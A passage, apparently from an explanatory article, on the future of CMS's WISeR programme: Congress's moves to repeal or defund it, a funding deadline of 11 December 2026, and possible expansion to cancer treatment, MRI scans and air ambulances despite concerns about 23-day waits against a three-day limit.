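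Congress may end the programme first. In July the Senate voted against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had approved a ban on funding it, and the temporary law that pays for it expires on 11 December 2026. If WISeR survives, CMS may expand it. An internal plan from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, although the official in charge said in June 2026 that CMS was not considering changes to the list. A 23-day wait for a letter could do far more harm to someone with cancer than to someone waiting for a knee operation, so before adding such treatments, CMS would need to show that every company can meet the three-day limit.
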